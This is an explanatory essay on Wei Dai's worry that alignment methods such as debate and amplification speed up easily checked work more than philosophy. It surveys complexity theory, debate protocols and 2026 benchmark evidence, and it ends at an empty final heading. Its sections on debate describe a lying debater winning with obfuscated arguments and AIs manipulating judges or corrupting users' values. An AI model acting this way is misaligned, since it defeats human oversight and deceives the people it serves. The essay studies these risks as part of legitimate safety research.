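# Do AI alignment methods speed up checkable problems and leave philosophy behind?

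## What did Wei Dai claim in 2018, and why did he think it mattered?

AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system try to do what the people it serves want. Most writing on the subject is about failures of alignment, but in December 2018 Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to online alignment forums, raised a worry that applies even when alignment succeeds. He suggested that several alignment methods would speed up some kinds of intellectual work more than others, and that philosophy might be among the kinds left behind. Dai follows the field from outside its research groups. In a comment on rival research programmes, he wrote as an observer relying only on what researchers publish online. He complained there that the approach of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had received at most a tenth as much public discussion as that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

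### Alignment, corrigibility and the order of discoveries

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which appeared a month before Dai's post, frames the alignment problem as how to create agents that act as their user intends. An AI aligned in this sense serves whoever is using it, and several users with conflicting aims can each have one. Researchers also call an AI corrigible if it helps its users and accepts their correction. The term originally had a narrower meaning: an agent with no incentive to stop its programmers from changing it or switching it off. Dai objected when Christiano applied the term to a company's assistant, because Google would be unlikely to let a customer rewrite or halt its AI.

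Differential intellectual progress grew out of a 2002 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people should hasten technologies that reduce danger and delay those that increase it. According to EA Forum's *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing all technology down. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes his biotechnology example, which is to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors and to hold back biological weapons for as long as possible. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the proposal in 2012 to cover every kind of intellectual progress, with Bostrom's version as a special case. They thought that a good outcome from a rapid rise of AI to superintelligence would depend partly on solving problems in decision theory and value theory, which are not technologies.

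The order of discoveries matters because a dangerous result often requires fewer discoveries than a safe one. LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress* explains that a friendly AI requires both the AI and a theory of how to make it friendly, while an unfriendly AI requires only the AI. Faster computers and better algorithms therefore add to the risk unless the theory keeps up. Muehlhauser and Salamon were recommending a policy, while Dai is describing how a technology can change the order of discoveries whether or not anyone intends it.

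### The third idea

Dai published *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* on 13 December 2018 (LessWrong, 2018), condensing three planned posts into a very brief one. The first idea is that humans have safety problems much like those of AI, so AI designers have a duty not to worsen these human problems and an opportunity to reduce them. The second is to give an AI a final goal that refers to what idealised humans would conclude. In the meantime, the AI would learn from actual humans, and it could stop using them as a guide if they became corrupted.

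In his third idea, Dai asserts that several approaches to alignment will speed up progress "analogous to solving problems that are low in the polynomial hierarchy" more than other kinds of progress. The hierarchy ranks computational problems by how many alternating rounds of claim and challenge it takes to check an answer, so problems low in it are comparatively easy to check. Dai writes that this would be bad if the good kind of progress, such as philosophy, is disproportionately high in the hierarchy or outside it entirely, or if people just don't know how to formulate such progress as problems low in it.

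Some of these conditions are harder to establish than others. To show that philosophy sits high in the hierarchy, or outside it, someone would first have to say what a philosophical problem looks like as a computation. The last condition holds as long as nobody knows how to put philosophical questions in an easily checkable form, even if philosophy is actually low in the hierarchy. Dai does not say which condition he believes, name the approaches he has in mind, or argue that they have the effect he describes. He asks only that more AI safety researchers be aware of the issue.

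Dai specifies that he is measuring the acceleration by comparing a world with aligned AI to a world with no AI. An aligned AI could push progress in a bad direction relative to a world with no AI and still push it in a good direction relative to a world with only unaligned AI. The third idea is therefore not an argument against alignment, since someone can accept it in full and still think aligned AI is far better than unaligned AI.

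Dai's reasons for counting philosophy as the good kind appear in the comments. One reader disagreed, arguing that reflection is dangerous and needs gut instinct as a check, since someone following a grand theory may endorse mass killing that instinct would rule out. Dai replied that people's instincts come from a narrow range of situations and cannot be trusted outside it. He gave the example of a game on a very powerful computer that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. He asked whether the player may shut it down, whether it helps to save the state first if the player never plans to resume, and whether it matters if identical creatures exist in other copies of the game. Refusing to shut anything down could also be a mistake, because if shutdown is permissible, the refusal wastes resources that could have done good elsewhere. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but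 the only remedy he saw was learning to do it better, perhaps with AI's help.

### Why an aligned AI might not correct the imbalance

Another reader found the third idea puzzling. They thought that if people would dislike the imbalance on reflection, an aligned and therefore corrigible AI would surely correct it.

Dai answered with a thought experiment. In a world without nuclear weapons, someone builds an aligned AI that is extremely good at developing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody develop such weapons. But if more than one nation has access to the AI, and the AI serves its user, the weapons arrive sooner relative to every other kind of knowledge and the world is worse off. The harm comes from having several users, because a single user who did not want the weapons could just not ask for them, while each of several rival nations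 has to consider what the others will ask for.

The case is an effective reply to this reader, because it describes an AI that is faithful to its user but harmful overall. It gives weaker support to the third idea, because Dai assumes the lopsided abilities and nothing in the story suggests that an alignment method would produce them.

The reader then asked whether a corrigible AI would soon acquire whatever abilities a different alignment approach would have given it, so that it could serve its user better. Dai conceded that this seemed to be an issue. It is a serious issue for anyone who hopes to fix the balance through the choice of alignment method, because users who want the missing abilities will ask for them. The reader wondered whether the AI might also have a blind spot for such retrofitting, and Dai agreed that this was one possible solution. He suggested another, an aligned AI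 that is especially good at coordinating with other AIs. Before anyone invents an AI that excels at developing nuclear weapons, the AIs could then agree not to develop them. He immediately doubted this suggestion, asking whether corrigibility would let a user override any such agreement. He wrote that if all else fails, stopping AI development may be the only way to avoid the bad effect.

### Where the remedy comes from

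Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, added a recommendation that readers often attach to the third idea, that researchers should build AI that advances philosophy faster than technology. Dai's post does not contain it. Shah posted a draft summary under Dai's post to check that he had understood it, then published the summary in the newsletter in December 2018. He wrote that AI should help people work out what they care about before they make drastic and irreversible changes. His example was a paradise of harmless recreational drugs, whose inhabitants would be unlikely to check whether it was what they had wanted. He concluded that researchers need to work on AI that differentially advances "our philosophical capabilities relative to other capabilities, such as technological ones".

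This version omits the polynomial hierarchy and the claim that particular alignment methods cause the imbalance. It keeps a broader contrast between philosophy and technology, which is easier to understand and act on, and which doesn't depend on any view about complexity theory. When Dai commented on the draft, he asked Shah to restore the idea that AI designers have an obligation and corrected the account of idealised humans, but he did not object to the sentence about philosophical capabilities.

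### An earlier exchange with Christiano

The worry predates the post by about two years. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, criticised methods in which an AI infers what people want from how they behave. He wrote that such an AI would have to do moral philosophy exactly as a human would, and do it well, although nobody can define what "exactly as a human would" means. In the comments, Dai said that few people outside a small group of institutions acknowledged this part of the problem.

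A forum user who had worked on these methods replied that researchers expect AI assistants to help with essentially all tasks, and that few regard moral philosophy as a separate activity that gains less from AI. This view was what worried Dai. He wrote that, historically, the activities that gain most or earliest from computers are the ones people understand best in computational or mathematical terms, such as scientific calculation, the search for proofs, and chess. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit, because people hardly understand what they are doing when they try to work out their values, or how they would recognise a correct answer.

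That argument rests on the history of computing and the difficulty of recognising a solution, and it doesn't need complexity theory. Dai keeps it in the 2018 post, in the condition about not knowing how to formulate philosophical progress. In the exchange under Armstrong's post, he says that AI in general favours well-understood activities, but two years later he blames several approaches to alignment in particular.

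Christiano answered Dai in the same discussion. He granted that AI might affect physical technology and philosophy differently, but thought Dai overestimated the difference, though he said he did not hold this belief very firmly. He tentatively expected philosophical errors to do only modest harm over the next "subjective century", meaning a hundred years' worth of experience or thought, however little calendar time that takes. He also resisted the older argument that building AI would lock in people's answers to a wide range of philosophical questions, so they must settle those questions first. He conceded that ignorance might be harmful on some questions, such as how to weigh haste against the risk of extinction and how to bargain effectively.

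Christiano was much surer that metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how to solve its problems) and the control of AI are separate problems, and that doubts about the first should not dampen his enthusiasm for his own work on the second. This is mainly advice about the division of labour. Dai could accept most of it, and replied that he did not want to discourage Christiano and knew of no better use of Christiano's time. Dai objected to researchers who did not mention the difficulty and so gave policymakers the wrong impression. The two men still disagreed about magnitudes, and neither had any measurements.

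### Five routes to a good outcome

Christiano's estimate of a modest loss would be badly wrong if a good future depends on answering hard philosophical questions. Dai (2019) argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that it depends on many of them. Assuming everything else about the AI went well, he could at first find three ways for things to go right. Others later suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic. The objections below come from Dai's post and the discussion under it, except where Shah is named.

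1. People solve all the important philosophical problems beforehand and program the solutions into the AI. The problems are very hard, as Shah's remark in the Alignment Newsletter about thousands of years of trying suggests, and competitive pressure gives developers little reason to wait.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI, which then solves the problems itself. But the nature of philosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little headway on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably cannot help much.
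3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to solve the problems. Philosophy has no counterpart to the experiments that keep science on course, so people might be unable to tell whether such an AI was helping them or leading them astray.
4. Humanity agrees to stop technological progress after AI but before it colonises space, and spends thousands or millions of years on a "long reflection". Somebody would have to keep the technology from leaking to people unwilling to wait, and that task would confer a corrupting amount of power.
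5. AIs remain corrigible to their users, some of whom care about getting philosophy right. The AIs keep these users safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until answers arrive, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

Shah put most hope in corrigibility and planned to tell his readers that it would "just work". Dai objected that somebody would first have to solve value corruption, the accidental or deliberate distortion of what people care about. An AI might produce more addictive games, or moral arguments that are very persuasive but wrong. Rival groups might also use their AIs to convert other people to their own values. Shah's Alignment Newsletter summary of a companion post by Dai explains that the attacker has the advantage because its success is easier to check. The attacker has a clear objective and can easily see whether the targets have begun to behave as desired,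 while the defender must tell manipulation apart from useful information.

Dai also argued that a cautious AI could not avoid the difficulty by consulting its user, because its questions could corrupt the user. Shah replied that such dangers exist without AI, and that a corrigible AI could hold back risky questions until it and its overseer had worked out a theory of value corruption. He thought deliberate corruption was largely a problem of incentives that policy should address. Dai acknowledged that his objections were not conclusive, but Shah admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism and removed it from the newsletter. Cooperation between AIs might ease the conflict. According to the Christmas issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Dai thought superintelligent AIs could be very good at cooperating, though on terms that reflect their relative power and may favour simple values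 over complex and uncertain ones.

Two commenters questioned the argument as a whole. Shmi suspected that Dai's list of five routes mostly reflected a lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had never called the list complete, and that when people work on a problem for some time and find only difficult approaches, this is evidence that the problem is hard. William_S asked a more damaging question, which was how much philosophy a pretty good future requires, as opposed to the best possible one. Dai agreed in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that there was a significant chance people would get lucky and find the necessary part easy, but he thought it unwise to rely on that chance when the aim is to minimise the risk of catastrophe. William_S accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because a great deal of value could be lost, but not as showing that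 a pretty good future requires enormous progress.

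## Why would debate and amplification favour problems that are easy to check?

The third idea also depends on the claim that some alignment techniques help most with problems low in the polynomial hierarchy. Dai did not name the techniques. Debate and amplification are natural candidates because the paper that introduced debate compared both with classes of computational problems, and Dai later wrote that this paper had largely inspired his thinking about metaphilosophy.

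### The hierarchy, level by level

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the question gets longer. They call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. One example is deciding whether a list of numbers is in ascending order, which takes a single pass down the list.

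A problem is in NP if a fast method can check a "yes" answer when given a short certificate. Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90? Finding one may mean trying dozens of candidates, but anyone given the certificate 83 can confirm it with one division, which gives exactly 97. The search gets much harder as the numbers grow, while the check still takes a single division.

One certificate does not appear to be enough at the next level. An example is the question of whether a logical formula, built from statements that can each be true or false, has a shorter formula that agrees with it on every input. "(A and B) or (A and not B)" does, because "A" always gives the same result. But a formula with a hundred different statements has 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, too many for anyone to test. A challenger makes the check manageable. The proposer offers a shorter formula, the challenger names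 one input on which the two formulas supposedly differ, and a judge works out both formulas on that input. If the proposer offered "B", for instance, the challenger could name the case where A is true and B is false. A shorter equivalent formula exists if some proposal survives every possible challenge.

Let q be the question and H the judge's fast check. An NP problem is to decide whether there exists an x for which H(q, x) holds. The formula problem is to decide whether there exists an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) holds. Each further level adds another "there exists" or "for all", in alternation, and the polynomial hierarchy consists of all these levels. PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, contains the whole hierarchy.

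### How debate and amplification climb it

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs on a zero-sum game that works in the same way. Two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the hope that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

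"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this one line of argument, rather than listing every consideration about beaches and weather, until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up. The full set of arguments and counterarguments is a huge tree, but if both debaters are strong, the single path they take through it is evidence about the whole tree.

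If a fast algorithm replaces the human judge, the length of the debate corresponds to a level of the hierarchy. Irving and colleagues match each length with a familiar way of training AI:

| Moves before the judge decides | Form of the question | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Learning from correct answers |
| One | There exists x: H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewards good answers |
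| Two | There exists x, for all y: H(q, x, y) | Second level | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n | n alternating quantifiers | Level n | n-round games |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | As many quantifiers as moves | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

A long debate can settle questions that no judge could work through alone. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below some very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After about 20 rounds, a range of a million numbers has shrunk to one, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime, so Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

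The general theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally in a debate of polynomial length. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Amplification also reaches PSPACE, by splitting questions into subquestions to a polynomial depth. A person who cannot answer a question directly splits it up, an AI answers the subquestions, and the person combines the results into an answer. The AI then trains on that answer so that it can handle harder questions in the next round. The two methods differ somewhat when the process is short. A two-round debate can find the best holiday destination if the judge can compare any two places, because an opponent can refute a wrong answer by naming a better place. Amplification has to organise the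 comparisons as a tree, which gets deeper as the number of destinations grows.

In theory, then, neither debate nor amplification is confined to the low levels. Ordinary training on human approval, in which one AI produces an answer and a person rates it, corresponds to NP, which is a low level. Debate and amplification were attempts to go beyond that limit, so the third idea fits ordinary training better than it fits either of them. If they do favour checkable problems, the cause must be something that the theorem assumes away. The theorem assumes enough rounds, a reliable judge and optimal play, and it applies only to questions for which a final check exists.

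### Short debates, fallible judges and imperfect play

Dai raised the problem of short debates himself, in a comment on *AI Safety via Debate* (ESRogs, 2018), an alignment forum post that linked to the paper. The paper recommends keeping statements short because a clever AI might manipulate the judge. Dai pointed out that the analogy with the hierarchy lets statements grow with the question. If every statement has to be short, a debate about a novel or a large program may need an impractical number of rounds. If the rounds are also few, the AIs will favour answers that they can defend briefly. Dai's example was software whose main virtue is good design. Debaters with no room to explain the design would optimise for size and speed.

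Irving accepted this point in a reply that Dai posted for him, but said that one could equally call it a bias towards answers "that we can be confident of". He thought the important question was whether short debates produce misleading answers or merely less precise ones, including "I don't know". That distinction matters for the safety of debate but less for the third idea, because an AI that designs fast software and says "I don't know" about ethics still speeds up software design much more than ethics.

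Dai also argued that debate disadvantages answers that rest on several weak lines of evidence. The paper's remedy is for debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was stated too confidently. But even an honest debater with limited time will be overconfident about some points, and the opponent can look for the worst of them. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this. The problem would affect philosophers more than mathematicians, because philosophers often defend a position by its overall fit with many intuitions, none of which is decisive.

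Debate also depends on good judges. People tend to accept an argument because they already like its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues did not know whether humans judge well enough for honesty to win. Their experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. Two AIs saw a handwritten digit, and the classifier saw only a few pixels that they chose to reveal. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest AI and a liar chose the six pixels, the honest AI won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it did not.

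This is encouraging evidence about judges who know less than the debaters. But every digit had an agreed label, and the debaters could not lie about the pixels. The paper acknowledges that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. It raises the specific question of whether an argument can move people away from mistaken moral sentiments.

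The remaining assumption is that debaters play optimally. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) explains that the original framework relied on an honest debater who could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater can do. It presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. This removes one unrealistic requirement, but training may still fail to find the honest strategy.

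### Flaws that neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with the computing power they have. In the original form of debate, a debater who cannot point to the flaw loses, so a liar can win with such an argument.

The factor problem shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime, and the number is too large for either AI to factor. Bob can know the claim is false, because a fast test can show that a number has other factors without finding them. Alice splits the range of possible factors in half and says that neither half contains one. Bob has to choose the half where she is wrong, but he can only guess. After many rounds he will almost certainly have guessed wrong at some point, and Alice's last statement will be true. The judge could run the test too in this case, but many arguments have no such test.

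Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and their colleagues proposed a way to deal with this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for debate training to support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch uses a new protocol called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and does not have to name the one that is false. In the factor problem, he could say that either half of the range might contain the factor. The designers aim to set the rewards so that a debater can no longer win by obfuscation.

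The protocol needs small changes in the probabilities not to change the result greatly, which UK AISI calls a stability assumption. That may be reasonable for many engineering questions, but it looks doubtful for moral arguments that multiply a tiny probability by enormous stakes, since a slight change in the probability can reverse the conclusion. The safety case also assumes "good human input", meaning that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions people will face.

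The sketch's scope is more direct evidence for an imbalance than anything in complexity theory. UK AISI imagines an AI that helps a developer with machine-learning research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements and keeps to areas where UK AISI expects people to have less systematic bias. These limits are sensible in a first safety case, but a system built within them would speed up AI research and give no help with ethics, even if every debate went perfectly.

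### Philosophy as a debate without a fixed end

Dai (2019) develops the comparison between philosophy and debate in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, describing philosophy as a slow method that people use on questions for which they have no better one. He likens mathematics to NP because mathematicians can end a dispute by producing a proof, perhaps with a few more rounds to find and repair mistakes. Philosophers keep producing arguments, counterarguments and replies, and there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle all their problems.

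Dai also compares philosophy to a machine, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its printed answers. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right, but nobody watching can tell when that has happened. For example, to determine whether a computer program will ever stop, the machine prints "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its final answer is always correct, but an observer who sees "no" can never be sure that it is final.

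These two comparisons have different consequences for debate. If the number of rounds philosophy needs grows only polynomially with the length of the question, philosophy could still be in PSPACE and within debate's theoretical reach. The revising machine can handle problems that no ordinary computer can solve in general, such as whether programs stop, and these lie far outside PSPACE. Dai gives no argument for choosing between the two. He also ranks philosophy high in complexity because it may be able to solve any problem, and so must be as complex as the hardest of them. But a general method can be slow even on easy problems, so its generality does not show that any particular philosophical question is hard.

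Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the whole approach in the comments under his own post, *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020). He wrote that most of Dai's descriptions would apply equally well to "thinking" or "reasoning", and that Dai's model of philosophy is also a model of choosing a chess move. He asked whether the talk of endless debate and revising machines meant anything more than that people can never be certain. Chess is a good test because players also search through moves and replies, but their game ends in a result that both sides accept and a novice can check against the rules.

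A debate about the formula problem ends once the challenger names one input and the judge works out two values. Dai's questions about the game with seemingly sentient creatures have no such ending. Dai asks whether the player may shut the game down, and whether the player must prevent the creatures' suffering or give them happier lives than they would naturally have. One debater might say that the player may shut it down because anyone could recreate the creatures from the number that seeded the game, and the other might ask whether that helps if nobody will. A judge can check whether the number reproduces the same creatures, but no comparable check shows whether creatures that nobody will recreate have lost anything.

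### Single questions and infinite families

Complexity classes describe infinite families of well-defined problems, but Dai's questions are single cases. Any single yes-or-no question is trivially in P, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which one. So it makes no sense to ask how high in the hierarchy the question of shutting down one particular game is.

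Mathematics provides a suitable family of problems. Given some axioms, a statement and a length limit, one can ask whether the statement has a proof within that limit. This is an NP problem, with the proof as its certificate. To do the same for ethics, someone would have to specify a family of cases, such as every possible simulated world and every action towards it, along with the correct verdict on each. Anyone who could specify those verdicts would already have much of the moral theory the debate was supposed to find.

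A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* argued that mathematicians can break a proof into small steps that anyone can verify, but philosophers have no agreed set of steps, so an argument nobody has thought of yet may overturn any step they take. The reader added that philosophers often ask questions nobody has precisely defined yet, and that a question becomes part of mathematics once someone supplies axioms and a clear description.

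The theorem is hard to apply to philosophy because it starts from a problem with right answers and then chooses a judge H to fit it. In practice the judge is a person, and the debaters learn whatever wins that person over. More rounds of debate add quantifiers in front of H, but they cannot correct H. The literal claim about philosophy's place in the hierarchy is therefore too ill-defined to be true or false. Dai's fallback condition, that people don't know how to put philosophical progress into a checkable form, still stands because it doesn't depend on that claim.

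### Judges on unfamiliar ground

Dai returned to the quality of the judge in May 2025, in the discussion under the debate safety case. He feared that debate would put human judges, or the AI models that simulate them, in situations unlike those they had learned from (distribution shift). A judge facing a new type of question might give a confused answer or fall for a manipulative argument. He wrote that philosophy is the general way for people to deal with unfamiliar questions, but that it is very slow.

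Irving replied that he broadly agreed. His team was looking for protocols that assume people are usually right on familiar questions and that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from those questions. The team soon published a post on this, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Irving conceded that if important questions are too far from familiar ones, the method will not be competitive with less careful methods.

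Irving also suggested formalising part of a subject. People could use their judgement on familiar questions to check a formal specification, then rely on the specification where their judgement is weaker. Dai did not think this was viable. He said that proposed formal solutions in philosophy had looked good at first but later proved flawed, and cited decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction. He knew of no formalisation that had held up over time.

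Irving thought both of Dai's examples had held up in the way that Newton's physics has, which is wrong but works over a wide range. Dai answered that nobody can formally describe where the philosophical theories are right. He also worried that philosophy is path-dependent, so that people who accept a wrong idea are hard to talk out of it. The split between analytic and continental philosophy seemed to him to be an example. He doubted that the process could withstand much outside pressure.

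Irving replied that people can know something about a theory's limits before they have a better one. Physicists began to see the limits of Newton's theory long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. A debate could likewise establish that a question falls outside the range of a known theory, even if the judge had no access to a better theory the AIs had discovered. Irving called having to do without the better theory a "capability cap", and thought it might be acceptable unless competition between AIs made that theory essential. He saw philosophy as similar, with known cases where older theories fail and several proposed replacements. Dai responded that decision theory is far more confused than that. The comparison with Newton is also weak because physicists can measure the speeds and distances at which they have tested a theory. Philosophers can find cases where a theory gives bad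 answers, but they have no similar scale for how far a new case is from the old ones.

Even if Irving's plan works, it protects users from bad philosophical answers without supplying good ones. He said the aim was to recognise when the hard philosophy had failed and still get value from other questions. That would make debate safer but also produce the uneven progress Dai warned about in 2018.

A third commenter thought Dai was conflating two problems. The first is that some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find. The commenter expected this to cause trouble in technical subjects before philosophy, and hoped for solutions that work in any subject. The second is that some questions have no true answer, so people can only weigh their intuitions and decide what they want. The commenter put ethics and decision theory in this second group and considered them irrelevant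 to whether debate works as a technique, but agreed that choosing a poor way to deliberate could waste most of the future's value. However, philosophers dispute whether ethics has true answers, so a developer who uses this division to decide what debate should cover is taking a side in that dispute.

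## Has AI advanced checkable work faster than philosophy?

Dai's worry contains three claims that need separate evidence: AI helps checkable work more than it helps philosophy, alignment methods are the cause, and the gap grows faster than it would without AI. By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI had helped mathematics and programming more than philosophy, but very little that alignment methods were responsible. The third claim still relied on argument.

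### Mathematics and software

The clearest gains are in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. When its hardest set, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a report that month by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98%.

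AI has also settled questions that mathematicians could not. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

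Some of AI's mathematics comes without such a check. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code. Somebody has to read the arguments in the rest to check them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error.

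An automatic checker helps both during and after training. During training, an AI attempts a problem many times, the checker grades each attempt, and training makes the reasoning behind the successful attempts more likely. After training, a similar checker can test new results, so a company can let an AI try thousands of approaches and keep one that passes.

Programmers have a weaker check in unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. That figure measures volume, not quality. Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for. Bodkin and colleagues also found that reviewers of leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line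 of code.

### Opinions about AI in philosophy

Much of the evidence about philosophy is opinion. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, says that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. This is the writer's impression, not a test result.

The philosopher William MacAskill is more enthusiastic. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said ChatGPT Pro had enormously boosted his work in formal analytic philosophy. He was developing a theory that variety has value in itself, so each further copy of the same kind of life adds less. ChatGPT helped him formalise mathematical parts of the theory that were beyond his training. His praise is also evidence of an imbalance, since the AI helped most with the part of the philosophy that most resembles mathematics.

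A contributor to the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) objects to comparing AI with a graduate assistant or a colleague, arguing that philosophy is a Socratic exercise between people. If that is right, even an excellent essay by an AI might not count as philosophical progress. But this objection is about the purpose of philosophy, and it could hold however well or badly AI reasons.

### Measured results

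Blind grading by philosophers is rare. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025 and had them rate anonymous answers by people and by an AI. The participants thought the AI was competent at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but weak in originality and in working through opposing positions. This finding comes from yearly interviews as well as the blind ratings. The study is weak evidence about the models of late 2026 because it had only 16 participants and included no AI later than 2025.

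The best measurements come from *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Redwood Research and Anthropic. The index is meant to measure reasoning on questions where nobody can verify the answer and people must rely on argument. It combines three tests, with 0 corresponding to random guessing and an estimated ceiling of about 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

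One of the tests covers decisions in which a person's choice is evidence about what a similar agent will do. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* gives a typical case. You and your copy each decide whether to give up one point so that the other gets two. If you both do, you each gain one point overall, and if neither does, you both get nothing. Causal decision theory recommends keeping the point, because your choice has no effect on your copy's. Evidential decision theory recommends giving it up, because your copy will probably choose as you do.

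Questions about what each theory recommends are easy to mark here, but nobody has an agreed way to mark which theory is right. The test has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as which choice it favours. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, only the 407 count towards the score, and guessing would get 40% of them right. Claude Fable 5 got 98%. Models have therefore almost mastered the checkable part of this subject, but the score doesn't measure whether they are any closer to the right theory.

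Another test, which makes up 60% of the index, measures how well a model judges arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. For example, a utilitarian and someone who rejects utilitarianism can both see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if the defender has limited the theory to finite cases.

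One example is a joke proof that facts can imply duties. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The expert raters gave this objection almost no credit, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. They gave nearly full marks to another critic, who points out that the second premise already contains the duty, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 rated the first objection 0.9 out of 1 for strength.

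The score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Epoch AI gives the estimated ceiling as 85, because the experts do not agree perfectly, and the best models remain well below it. Cooper and colleagues loosely predict that scores will approach the ceiling from about August 2027, so on this skill philosophy may trail by a year or two and then catch up. However, the ratings come from a handful of researchers, one of whom supplied about two thirds of them, and a model that understood philosophy better than the raters would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The index also does not measure how well models produce new arguments, which its designers hope to add.

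The remaining test looks for contradictions. For example, a model that gives a claim a 40% probability should not give a 50% probability to that claim and another both being true. The test needs no answer key, so it works in any branch of philosophy, but a model could pass it with a consistent set of false beliefs. The best models also score well below the maximum on this test.

The *AI Philosophy Competition* will allow a more direct comparison with human standards. It invited original essays written mainly by AI, which a panel including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and results are due at the end of January. They will show how good the best essays are, but not how much AI has sped up philosophy. Comparing philosophy with mathematics is also difficult because some philosophical progress could go unrecognised. If an AI had already found the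 right theory of ethics, no equivalent of the Lean community could certify it the next day.

### Did alignment methods cause the difference?

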